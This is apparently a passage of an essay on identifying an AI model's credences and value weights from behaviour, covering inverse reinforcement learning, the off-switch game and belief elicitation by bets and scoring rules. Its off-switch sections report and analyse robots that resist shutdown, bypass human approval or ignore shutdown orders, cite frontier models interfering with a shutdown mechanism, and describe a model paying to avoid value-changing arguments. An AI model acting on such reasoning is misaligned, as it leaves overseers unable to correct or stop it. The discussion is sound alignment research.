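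*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing which environments to use. The method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the agent is optimal apart from a known amount of noise.

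These results vary with what the reward is allowed to depend on. If it depends only on the state, a single environment is sometimes enough. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this holds when every shaping term except a constant one would make the reward depend on the action as well. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the agent can collect its refund for the state it actually reaches. Tolls and refunds then cancel whatever the transitions are, so changing the transitions alone will never reveal the shaping.

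The results also depend on how the observer assumes the agent turns rewards into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares a perfectly optimal agent with two kinds of noisy agent. A noisy agent's behaviour in one environment reveals how its reward ranks all policies there, because its mistakes show which actions it considers nearly as good as the best. An optimal agent's behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best. Neither result is guaranteed to hold in a new environment. If the transitions differ in even one state, two reward functions that fit the old data equally well can be as far apart as the paper's measure allows.

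They also consider what happens if the observer's model of the agent is wrong. An observer who assumes a standard form of noise (Boltzmann rationality) will still identify the best policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To recover the full ranking of policies, the observer can be wrong only about the amount of noise. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantees if the model is wrong in any way. No standard model guarantees the right answer if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or about the transitions the agent expects. Econometricians usually assume that the agent's expectations match the true probabilities.

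Some agents do not discount by a constant factor per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of an agent that divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$. The agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL cannot, in general, learn enough about the rewards of such agents to identify the policy that would be best for them.

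### The reward an uncertain agent acts on

Each of these theorems assumes that the agent has one reward function. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure which of several reward functions $R_k$ is correct, and that it has credence $p_k$ in each and gives it weight $w_k$. If the agent maximises expected value, it chooses the policy $\pi$ with the largest $\sum_k p_k w_k J(\pi; R_k)$.

Return is linear in reward. If a policy is fixed, so are the probabilities of all the states and actions it leads to, and the return is the sum of the rewards for those states and actions, each multiplied by its probability and discount. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and adding two reward functions together adds their returns. Therefore

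$$\sum_k p_k w_k\, J(\pi; R_k) = J\Big(\pi;\ \sum_k p_k w_k R_k\Big)$$

The left-hand side describes an agent that is unsure what is worth pursuing, and the right-hand side describes one that has no doubts and pursues the single reward $\bar{R} = \sum_k p_k w_k R_k$. The two agents agree on the value of every policy, so they behave the same way. The equation holds for any transitions and any discount factor, as long as the agent's credences don't change while it acts. It also covers diminishing returns if the state includes a record of the work already done.

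IRL that works perfectly will recover $\bar{R}$, but not the credences and weights behind it, because the substitution in the earlier proof leaves $\bar{R}$ unchanged.

A small example with models A and B shows this. Each model can go left to a laboratory, where it makes one unit of progress on animal suffering, or right to a clinic, where it makes two units of progress on human illness. The task then ends. Each unit of progress on a goal is worth the weight of that goal's hypothesis if the goal is the right one, and nothing otherwise. In environment 1, both routes always work. In environment 2, the route to the laboratory fails half the time, and the model then makes no progress. Each value in the table is credence × weight × expected units of progress.

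| | Going left | Going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, environment 1 | 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5 | left |
| Model B, environment 1 | 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | left |
| Model A, environment 2 | 0.75 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.25 × 1 × 2 = 0.5 | right |
| Model B, environment 2 | 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 | right |

From the first environment alone, an auditor would learn that the effective weight of goal 1 is more than twice that of goal 2. The second shows that it is less than four times as large. By trying other success rates for the left-hand route, the auditor would find that both models switch at two-thirds, where 0.75 × 2/3 equals 0.5, as would Model D. This gives the exact ratio of three to one, but the ratio is the same for all three models.

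Noise doesn't help either. Suppose both models are noisy in the way Cao and colleagues assume, with a noise level of 0.25. Each goes left about 73% of the time in environment 1 and about 38% of the time in environment 2. An auditor who knows the noise level can work out the effective weights, 0.75 and 0.25, instead of just their ratio. But the size of the weights now also matters, so the auditor must find three unknowns (one credence and two weights) from only two numbers.

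IRL doesn't reveal which hypotheses the agent is considering either. A model could be evenly split between the hypothesis that only animal suffering matters and the hypothesis that both goals matter, with a unit of progress on either worth half as much. If both hypotheses have a weight of 1, a unit of progress on animal suffering is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to it, and a unit on human illness is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its $\bar{R}$ is the same as for Models A, B and D, although it has no doubt that animal suffering matters.

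None of this is a failure by Amin and Singh's standard, which treats reward functions as the same if they lead to the same behaviour everywhere, because these models share a single reward function. The standard is sensible for predicting what an agent will do in a new environment, since $\bar{R}$ is enough for that as long as the agent's credences don't change. But the comparison with dollars and cents doesn't carry over to credence and weight, because a model's credence affects whether its confidence reports are accurate and which kind of retraining would change its behaviour, whereas nothing else about a person depends on which unit they count in.

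### When the agent's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how well the agent plans, or at least how noisy it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They are mainly interested in people, who make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They describe an agent as a reward function paired with a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both.

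Without further assumptions, any reward function fits the agent's behaviour, because some planner would always turn it into the observed policy. Whatever an assistant did to serve the agent on this basis, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest available:

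- The agent has no preferences, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner picks whatever gives the most immediate reward.
- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and its planner picks whatever gives the least immediate reward.

The proof starts with any program that produces a planner and a reward that together fit the policy. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the three needs a much longer program than the simplest explanation does.

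Even when an agent is competently pursuing some reward, its behaviour also fits an agent that has the opposite reward and always plans to do as badly as possible by it. The two explanations are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs. Judging by behaviour alone, a model that devotes itself to reducing animal suffering could instead want more of it and always choose the worst actions for achieving that. Watching the model in more environments would not necessarily help, because it could choose the worst actions for its goal in all of them.

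Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that an accurate account of human planning would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument may be weaker for an artificial agent that plans by a short, known algorithm. The problem of the opposite reward does not depend on the conjecture.

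The usual reply is that modest assumptions about rationality rule out the absurd explanations. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and hope that a few of these assumptions and enough data will let us infer the rest. Skalse and Abate's result for noisy agents suggests that little may be needed in some cases. If an agent takes its best actions more often than any others, it can't be a perfectly incompetent agent with the opposite reward, and its behaviour shows which policies are best for it.

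The reply works for the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, but assumptions about how well an agent plans do not separate Model A from Model B. Both plan perfectly, so even the strongest such assumption fits both. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to assume something about what the models believe or how much they think is at stake.

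## What a response to evidence or an offer of correction shows

A single reward function describes an agent with doubts about its values only while the agent's credences stay the same. An auditor can try to change those credences by giving a model evidence about which value hypothesis is correct, then observing its response. Models A and B should respond, because they treat the question as open, and Model D should not change its behaviour. Evidence can therefore distinguish doubt from settled pluralism, which menus of options and new environments cannot do. But A and B respond in exactly the same way, so this test does not distinguish credence from weight.

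### Doubts that evidence can reach

Suppose a panel of experts spends a year on the question and then names one of the two goals. Models A and B accept that the panel will name the right goal with probability 3/4, whichever goal that is. If it names human illness, A and B change their split from 75/25 to 50/50, while D stays at 75/25.

The evidence must be about what is worth pursuing. News that a promising treatment had failed could also change D's hours, because it affects how much an hour's work achieves.

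The model must also think that evidence could bear on its doubts. Arbital's page on moral uncertainty, now hosted by LessWrong, describes an agent whose values depend on a fair quantum coin that was tossed inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. The agent's utility function is $U_1$ for heads and $U_2$ for tails. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave as if it had the single utility function $0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$. Similarly, a model might doubt that only animal suffering matters but believe that no argument or observation could count either way. It would ignore the panel, just as D does.

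In another example on the same page, an agent values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if he didn't, so it has a reason to study history. We could describe this agent as unsure of its values, or as having settled values that depend on a fact it doesn't know. Its response to evidence fits both descriptions, and shows only that it is unsure about something relevant to its choices.

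### Why A and B respond alike

The *likelihood* $l_k$ of a piece of evidence is the probability that it would turn up if hypothesis $k$ were correct. When the panel names human illness, $l_1$ is 0.25 and $l_2$ is 0.75, so the evidence favours goal 2 by three to one. Bayes' rule gives the new credence in each hypothesis as $l_k p_k$ divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. An expected-value maximiser then chooses the $x$ that maximises

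$$\sum_k \frac{l_k p_k}{\sum_j l_j p_j}\, w_k\, v_k(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j l_j p_j} \sum_k l_k\,(p_k w_k)\, v_k(x)$$

The fraction in front is the same for every option, so the choice depends only on the likelihoods and the old effective weights. Those weights favoured goal 1 by three to one, so evidence favouring goal 2 by three to one makes the new weights equal.

The table adds the model from the earlier proof that was 99% sure of goal 2.

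| | Credence before (goal 1 / goal 2) | Credence after | Weight | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 1 | 50 / 50 |
| Model B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 50 / 50 |
| 99% sure of goal 2 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.003 / 0.997 | 75 / 0.25 | 50 / 50 |
| Model D | no doubt between them | no doubt between them | 0.75 / 0.25, fixed | 75 / 25 |

The third model's credence in goal 1 falls by less than one percentage point, yet it moves as many hours as A and B, whose credences fall by 25 points. A large change in behaviour therefore doesn't show a large change in belief. The auditor can still infer how strongly the model treated the evidence as favouring goal 2, because the ratio of its effective weights fell by a factor of three.

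Further evidence only multiplies the effective weights by further likelihoods, so choices never reveal the prior, the probabilities someone has before seeing the evidence. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's theorem therefore gives Bayesian statistics no foundation in behaviour.

The derivation assumes that A and B assign the same likelihoods to the evidence and that every option gets its value from the two hypotheses. If a constant prize were also on offer, the fraction in front would matter. That fraction contains credences without weights, so bets with such prizes need separate treatment.

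### Plans and the price of information

The auditor could instead ask the model to commit itself before the panel reports. A contingent plan specifies an option $x_E$ for each possible verdict $E$, and its expected value is

$$\sum_k p_k w_k \sum_E l_k(E)\, v_k(x_E)$$

Credence and weight again appear only as a product, so A and B rank all such plans in the same order. Both would plan to split their hours 90/10 if the panel names animal suffering and 50/50 if it names human illness.

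The formula also determines what a model would pay for the report. Without it, the best that A or B can do is $0.75 \ln 75 + 0.25 \ln 25$, or about 4.04. With it, their plan is worth

$$0.5625 \ln 90 + 0.0625 \ln 10 + 0.375 \ln 50 \approx 4.14$$

Here 0.5625 is goal 1's effective weight of 0.75 times the 0.75 chance that the panel names it if it is the right goal, and the other numbers come from similar products. The gain of 0.1 is worth about 9 of the 100 hours. Both models would give up as many as 43 hours for an infallible panel's answer. Even the model that is 99% sure of goal 2 would do so, although it is nearly certain what the panel will say, because so much is at stake in the remaining 1%.

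D would pay nothing for a verdict, since none would change its plan. An auditor can therefore test for doubt by charging for information, without producing any evidence. But the amount an AI would pay does not show how its doubt divides into credence and weight.

Economists have a method that seems to avoid this limit. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that researchers can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information treatments, if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. If the researchers know how the information relates to the truth, one treatment is enough. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes using the method to study discrimination, where an employer may reject applicants out of dislike or because of beliefs about them.

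The extra information comes from frequencies. Model A thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the panel will name animal suffering, while Model B thinks the chance is 50%. If each model saw verdicts as often as it expected to, A would choose the 90/10 split in 62.5% of cases and B in 50%, so an auditor could tell them apart. Lu's method needs this match between the agent's beliefs and the frequencies the researcher observes. An employer's beliefs might match, because an employer sees many applicants and may have learned how often each kind turns up. But the truth about which goal is worth pursuing does not vary from one test to the next, so there is no reason to expect a match in tests of values. If an auditor ran the panel test a thousand times, A and B would see the same mix of verdicts and make the same choices equally often.

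### The off-switch game

A person who stops a machine gives it evidence about what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use this idea to ask when a robot would let someone switch it off. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but, unlike the human, isn't sure how much utility its planned action would bring.

1. The robot acts at once, switches itself off, or defers by announcing its plan and waiting. Switching off is worth 0.
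2. If the robot defers, the human either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.
3. A rational human lets the plan go ahead if it would do good and stops it if it would do harm.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan will bring a gain of $a$ with probability $p$, and otherwise a loss of $b$. Acting at once is worth $pa - (1-p)b$. Deferring is worth $pa$, because the human prevents the loss. Deferring therefore beats the better of the other two options by

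$$\Delta = \min\{\,pa,\ (1-p)\,b\,\}$$

Each term is a probability times a stake. For a robot with more complicated beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the average size of the possible gains and losses in place of $a$ and $b$. The incentive $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could do good but could also do harm.

Two robots can accept correction on the same terms even if one is much more confident in its plan. Suppose one robot is 90% sure that its plan is good, with a gain of 1 if it is right and a loss of 9 if it is wrong. The other thinks its plan is equally likely to be good or bad, with a gain of 1.8 if it is good and a loss of 1.8 if it is bad. For both robots, acting at once has an expected value of 0 and deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.9. Both would therefore still defer if asking the human reduced that value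 by any amount less than 0.9.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the more uncertain a robot is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. In their main example, the robot's beliefs about the plan's utility form a bell curve, and they measure its uncertainty by the curve's standard deviation. Doubling every gain and loss doubles the standard deviation without changing any probability. A robot can therefore have a strong incentive to preserve its off switch because the stakes are high, even if it doesn't seriously doubt the plan.

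A robot that knows exactly what its plan is worth has nothing to learn from a rational human, but it loses nothing by deferring, so it may still defer. If it thinks the human might make a mistake, it won't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extend the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. They point out that when the human has only two choices, any irrationality amounts to some probability of choosing the wrong one. If the human approves a good plan with probability $r$ and mistakenly approves a bad one with probability $m$, deferring is worth $r \cdot pa - m \cdot (1-p)b$. The two robots still agree on this value. For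 example, with a human who is right 80% of the time, deferring is worth 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 to both.

The robots can differ if the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, a case Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider. With their formula and a noise level of 1, deferring is worth about 0.658 to the confident robot and 0.645 to the other. The human almost never approves a plan that would lose 9, but often blocks one that would gain only 1. The two robots no longer interpret the human's answer in the same way, which violates the assumption behind the proof. To use this difference, an auditor would have to know how the robot expects human mistakes to vary with the stakes.

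### Objections to the game

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the game leaves out an important option. A robot that is unsure what people want could resist shutdown, learn all it can by watching people, and then act on that knowledge. It would usually expect this to go better than letting people switch it off. Designers can't prevent this by making human behaviour uninformative, because the robot has a reason to defer only if people's choices track the right answer, and in that case it can learn from them. Any remaining doubt works like the sealed coin, and the robot acts on a fixed average of the utility functions it still considers possible.

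Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It can ask what the colour is, and then it has no use for correction. The post also includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the objection. Russell replies that "keep observing" is itself a plan, and that the robot should put this plan to the human unless the plan is certain to be harmless. He also argues that the robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability. Yudkowsky answers that the robot will stop deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and protect itself in advance.

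Russell's second reply is convincing for examples like the paperclips, where the AI never considers the goals people really have. It helps an auditor less, because on either view the robot's willingness to accept correction depends on what it still expects to learn from people. If Model A thought it had nothing left to learn from them, it would have no more reason than Model D to accept correction, however much doubt it still had.

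Refusing correction does not show certainty either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is unsure whether a number $\theta$ in its reward function is 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is really worth $2 - 52\theta$, but a programming error makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$. The risky action seems to be worth 2 or 54, so the robot prefers it whatever it believes about $\theta$. It ignores an order to shut down, even when the true result is a loss of 50. Programming the robot to obey the order solves the problem in this version of the game, but not in one where the robot can avoid situations where people can give the order.

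Other refusals come from doubts about the human. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob, which thinks a hotel booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. At 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it were free, but would book whatever she said. A test of whether a model seeks information is therefore different from a test of whether it accepts correction.

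Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the AI about some things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI helping someone delete files. The human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. Running legacy code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, while running modern code loses 5 on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75. An observer would see the AI bypass the human half the time, although both want the same thing and neither doubts it. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

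A model might also accept correction because its designers made deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an agent with five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference first and task success last. This agent would accept correction even if it had no doubts about the task.

Experiments on language models can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which a small model had to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and warns that choosing KEEP does not show that the model has a motive to preserve itself. The paper also cites Schlatter and colleagues, who found that some frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. On the game's account,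 a model might do this because it was sure the task was worth finishing, or because it had doubts but did not trust the shutdown signal to resolve them.

### How real agents depart from the model

Real agents may disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose Model B trusts the panel less than A does and treats its verdict as favouring human illness by only three to two. B then moves to about 67/33, while A moves to 50/50. An auditor who assumed that both models gave the verdict the same weight might conclude that B was more confident in animal suffering to begin with, when it was less confident. Likelihoods are especially hard to agree on for moral arguments, because it is difficult even to say how probable a persuasive argument for animal welfare would be if animal welfare didn't matter.

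Agents may also fail to update. Neth points out that following Bayes' rule exactly is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. A model that has doubts but overlooks the evidence will look like Model D. Persuasion experiments on language models have the opposite problem, since a model's answers may shift even if it hasn't weighed any evidence.

An argument can change a hypothesis's weight as well as its credence. A film about factory farming might make it seem more likely that reducing animal suffering is the right goal, or it might make the stakes seem higher if it is. If the film doubles the odds on goal 1, the ratio of A's effective weights goes from 3:1 to 6:1, and A moves to a split of about 86/14. If the film doubles the weight instead, A moves to the same split.

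The film could even change Model D, by altering how much it cares about each goal without giving it any doubts. D would then reallocate its hours as a doubter would, and the auditor would mistake it for A or B. Asking for a plan in advance could reveal the difference, if the model can foresee how it will respond. Before the panel reports, A and B plan to follow the evidence and will give up hours to see it. But if D expects an argument to turn it into a model that splits its hours 50/50, it would give up about 12 of its 100 hours to avoid hearing the argument, because that split is a worse use of the time by its present values.

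## Bets and scored forecasts

In the tests so far, everything on offer got its value from the two goals, so the tests could only measure the product of credence and weight. A bet adds a prize whose value doesn't come from either goal. If the prize is worth the same to a model whichever hypothesis is true, the most the model will give up for the bet, as a fraction of the prize, equals its credence, so Models A and B will bet differently. But a model's choices cannot show that the prize is worth the same to it either way. If it isn't, a model with B's beliefs can bet exactly as A does.

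### How a bet reveals a credence

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring belief by the price of a ticket that pays one unit of money if an event happens and nothing otherwise. To someone who maximises expected money, the ticket is worth the probability they assign to the event. If such a person would pay at most 30p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, their credence in rain is 0.3. Ramsey had also used bets, and Savage later dropped the requirement that the agent be neutral about risk. Savage's agent only has to say which of two events it would rather stake a prize on, and its answer shows which event it thinks more likely.

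Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains why these theorists chose bets over other actions. A bettor tries to profit from the way the world is, not to change it, so a bet should reveal the bettor's beliefs to anyone who knows a few basic facts about their preferences, such as that they like money.

Suppose the auditor pays in compute credits, and each model values a credit at 1, on the same scale as the weights, whichever hypothesis is true. A ticket that pays one credit if hypothesis 1 is true then distinguishes all three models, because it is worth 0.75 to Model A, 0.5 to Model B and 0 to Model D. Model D would also pay nothing for a ticket on hypothesis 2, since it is sure that neither goal is the only one worth pursuing.

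It does so because the credit fixes the scale of the utilities. The earlier proof rescales the utilities to offset different credences, which the analyst cannot do if a credit must be worth 1 under both hypotheses.

The credit also lets the evidence test tell the two models apart. Before the panel of experts reports, a unit of progress on goal 1 is worth 0.75 credits to both A and B. After the panel names human illness, the unit is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 credits to A and 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 credits to B. The two models still divide their hours alike, but they now disagree about how many credits an hour's work is worth. They disagree because A had given this verdict a 37.5% chance and B had given it 50%. Updating divides the value each model places on both goals by the probability it had given the verdict, but does not change the value of the credit.

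### Scored forecasts

An auditor can also ask a model for a number and pay according to how accurate it is. A *scoring rule* is a formula for the payment, and it is *proper* if the agent expects to earn most by reporting its real credence. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, use a version of the rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950. If the model reports $r$ for hypothesis 1, it receives $2 - (1-r)^2$ credits if the hypothesis is true and $2 - r^2$ if it is false. With a credence of $p$, it expects to receive

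$$p\,[2-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[2-r^2] = 2 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it lowers the expected payoff unless $r = p$. Model A's expected payoff is 1.8125 credits if it reports 0.75, and 1.75 if it reports either 0.5 or 1. Model B's expected payoff is highest if it reports 0.5.

The rule gives a model a reason to report its credence honestly, even if no one else knows that credence beforehand. This works only if the model maximises expected credits and values a credit equally in both cases.

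### A prize worth more under one hypothesis

*Model C* has the same credences as B (0.5 each) and the same weights (1.5 and 0.5). Unlike B, it values a credit at 1.5 if hypothesis 1 is true and at 0.5 if hypothesis 2 is true.

A ticket on hypothesis 1 is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to C. A credit that C is certain to receive is worth 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so C will pay 0.75 credits for the ticket, just as A will. If a credit is worth $c_1$ under hypothesis 1 and $c_2$ under hypothesis 2, the best report under Brier's rule is

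$$r = \frac{p\,c_1}{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_2}$$

For C this is also 0.75. The evidence test fails too. After the verdict for human illness, a unit of goal 1 is worth 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 to C, and a certain credit is worth 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75. The unit is therefore worth 0.5 credits, the same as for A.

| | Credence in hypothesis 1 | Price of a ticket on it | Best report | Unit of goal 1 before the verdict | Unit of goal 1 after |
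|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

All the prices are in credits. An auditor who assumed that a credit is worth the same to C whichever hypothesis is true would conclude that C is 75% confident in hypothesis 1, when C is only 50% confident.

C is more natural than B, though it may look contrived. Suppose a model wants compute only to make progress on its goals, and each credit buys one unit of progress on whichever goal turns out to be right. A credit is then worth the weight of the true hypothesis, which is 1.5 or 0.5 for a model with these weights. B would have to want compute for some reason unrelated to how much was at stake.

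This is a serious problem for bets about values. A model that wants resources to pursue its goals will value them equally under both hypotheses only if its weights are equal, and the weights are part of what the auditor is trying to find out. The auditor could correct for unequal weights by giving C three credits under hypothesis 2 for every one under hypothesis 1. But to know that three was the right number, the auditor would need to know the ratio of the weights, and could then already work out the credences from how C divides its hours.

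Changing the scoring rule would not help. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proves this for every scheme in which an agent reports a belief and receives a payment that depends on what happens. Take two agents with the same preferences and different beliefs, such as A and C. For both to report honestly, A must prefer the payments attached to the report 0.75 to those attached to 0.5, and C must prefer the reverse. But A and C rank all payments in the same order, so at least one of them will misreport.

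### Mr Smith, and bets in two currencies

Robert Aumann gave the best-known example of the problem in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances before she agrees to the operation. A decision theorist invites him to bet on the outcome, but money may not have the same value to him if she dies.

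Baccelli considers four ways the man might react to her death. In one, he would be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much. If he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, he will bet as though the chance of success were two-thirds, because success gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 and failure only 0.5 × 0.5. His choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the theorist can't tell from them that two-thirds is wrong. Model C is in the same situation. In another variation, he would be so devastated that nothing would matter to him. He would then never stake anything on her death, and the theorist would conclude that he is certain she will survive.

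Mr Smith's bets can reveal the other two reactions. Suppose that losing his wife would make him cautious, so that $x$ dollars would then be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. He can bet either on the operation's failure, to which he gives a 50% chance, or on an event with a 10% chance that can occur only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100 he prefers the unlikely event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of $9 he prefers to bet on failure, because 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × 3. No single set of probabilities explains both choices. If losing her would instead make him an ascetic who wanted as little money as possible, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

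Choices can therefore sometimes refute the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, but they can never confirm it. Checking with a second kind of prize does not solve this, as the dollar and yen example in Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's 1990 paper shows. In the three possible states, a dollar trades for 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state. If a dollar is worth the same in every state, each state has a probability of one third. But the agent treats a dollar and its equivalent in yen as interchangeable, so it is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An observer who assumes that a yen is worth the same in every state will conclude that the first state is the most likely, because the smallest sum there is as attractive as the larger sums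 in the other states. The inferred probabilities are proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150, which gives 0.4054, 0.3243 and 0.2703.

The two sets of probabilities fit the same choices, and each currency's value looks constant if all the bets are in that currency. At least one value must vary, since the exchange rate does, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show which, or whether both do. If bets in compute credits and bets in some other prize gave different credences, an auditor would know that something was wrong. The auditor would learn less from matching credences, because both prizes could be worth three times as much under hypothesis 1.

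Savage replied to Aumann that the problem was serious but he would put up with it until someone found a better approach. He also suggested describing the prizes more fully, for instance as "$50 and the operation has failed", so that their value no longer depends on anything left out. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then need the agent to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

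### Proposed repairs

Some proposals deal with an agent's other interests in the outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to elicit an expert's probability for an event. Kadane first published this work with Robert Winkler in 1988. All three methods work if utility is linear in money. If it isn't, lotteries still work under a *no-stakes condition*, meaning the expert has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and promissory notes need both this condition and vanishingly small payments.

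A model's other stakes can distort the probability inferred from its bets. Suppose a model has 100 credits, values credits logarithmically, and will receive another 200 if the panel names animal suffering. One more credit would then be worth a third as much after that verdict as after the other. If the model gives the verdict a probability of 0.75, it will accept small bets as though the probability were 0.5, because 0.75/300 equals 0.25/100. An auditor who knew about the 200 credits could correct for them. In 1999 Jean-Yves Jaffray and Edi Karni proposed a way to infer such hidden payments from choices before eliciting the belief. As Tsakas points out, their method does not help if the agent cares about the states themselves.

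Karni's 2009 mechanism does not require knowing the agent's attitude to risk. The agent reports a credence $r$ in an event, and a computer draws a random number $z$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is no higher than $r$, the agent gets a bet that pays a prize if the event happens. If $z$ is higher, it gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability $z$. Suppose Model A's credence is 0.75 but it reports 0.9. The exaggeration changes the result only when $z$ falls between 0.75 and 0.9, when A gets a bet that it thinks has a 75% chance of paying instead of a lottery with a better chance. Similarly, if A understates its credence, it can get a lottery with a worse chance of paying than it thinks the bet has.

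Sandroni and Shmaya achieve the same thing with a scoring rule. The auditor halves Brier's score and uses the result as the agent's probability of winning a fixed prize, instead of awarding the score in credits. Like Karni, they assume that the agent has probabilities and prefers a higher chance of the better prize to a lower one. People can still misunderstand the task. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* tested two forms of Karni's mechanism in the laboratory and found that a "clock" version was more accurate than one in which participants declare a probability, as long as enough participants were naïve.

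Both methods fail on model C. C values a bet on hypothesis 1 as much as a lottery with a 75% chance of a credit, so it reports 0.75 to Karni's mechanism. The auditor can't detect the error by testing whether C prefers better chances to worse ones, because A passes that test and C makes the same choices as A.

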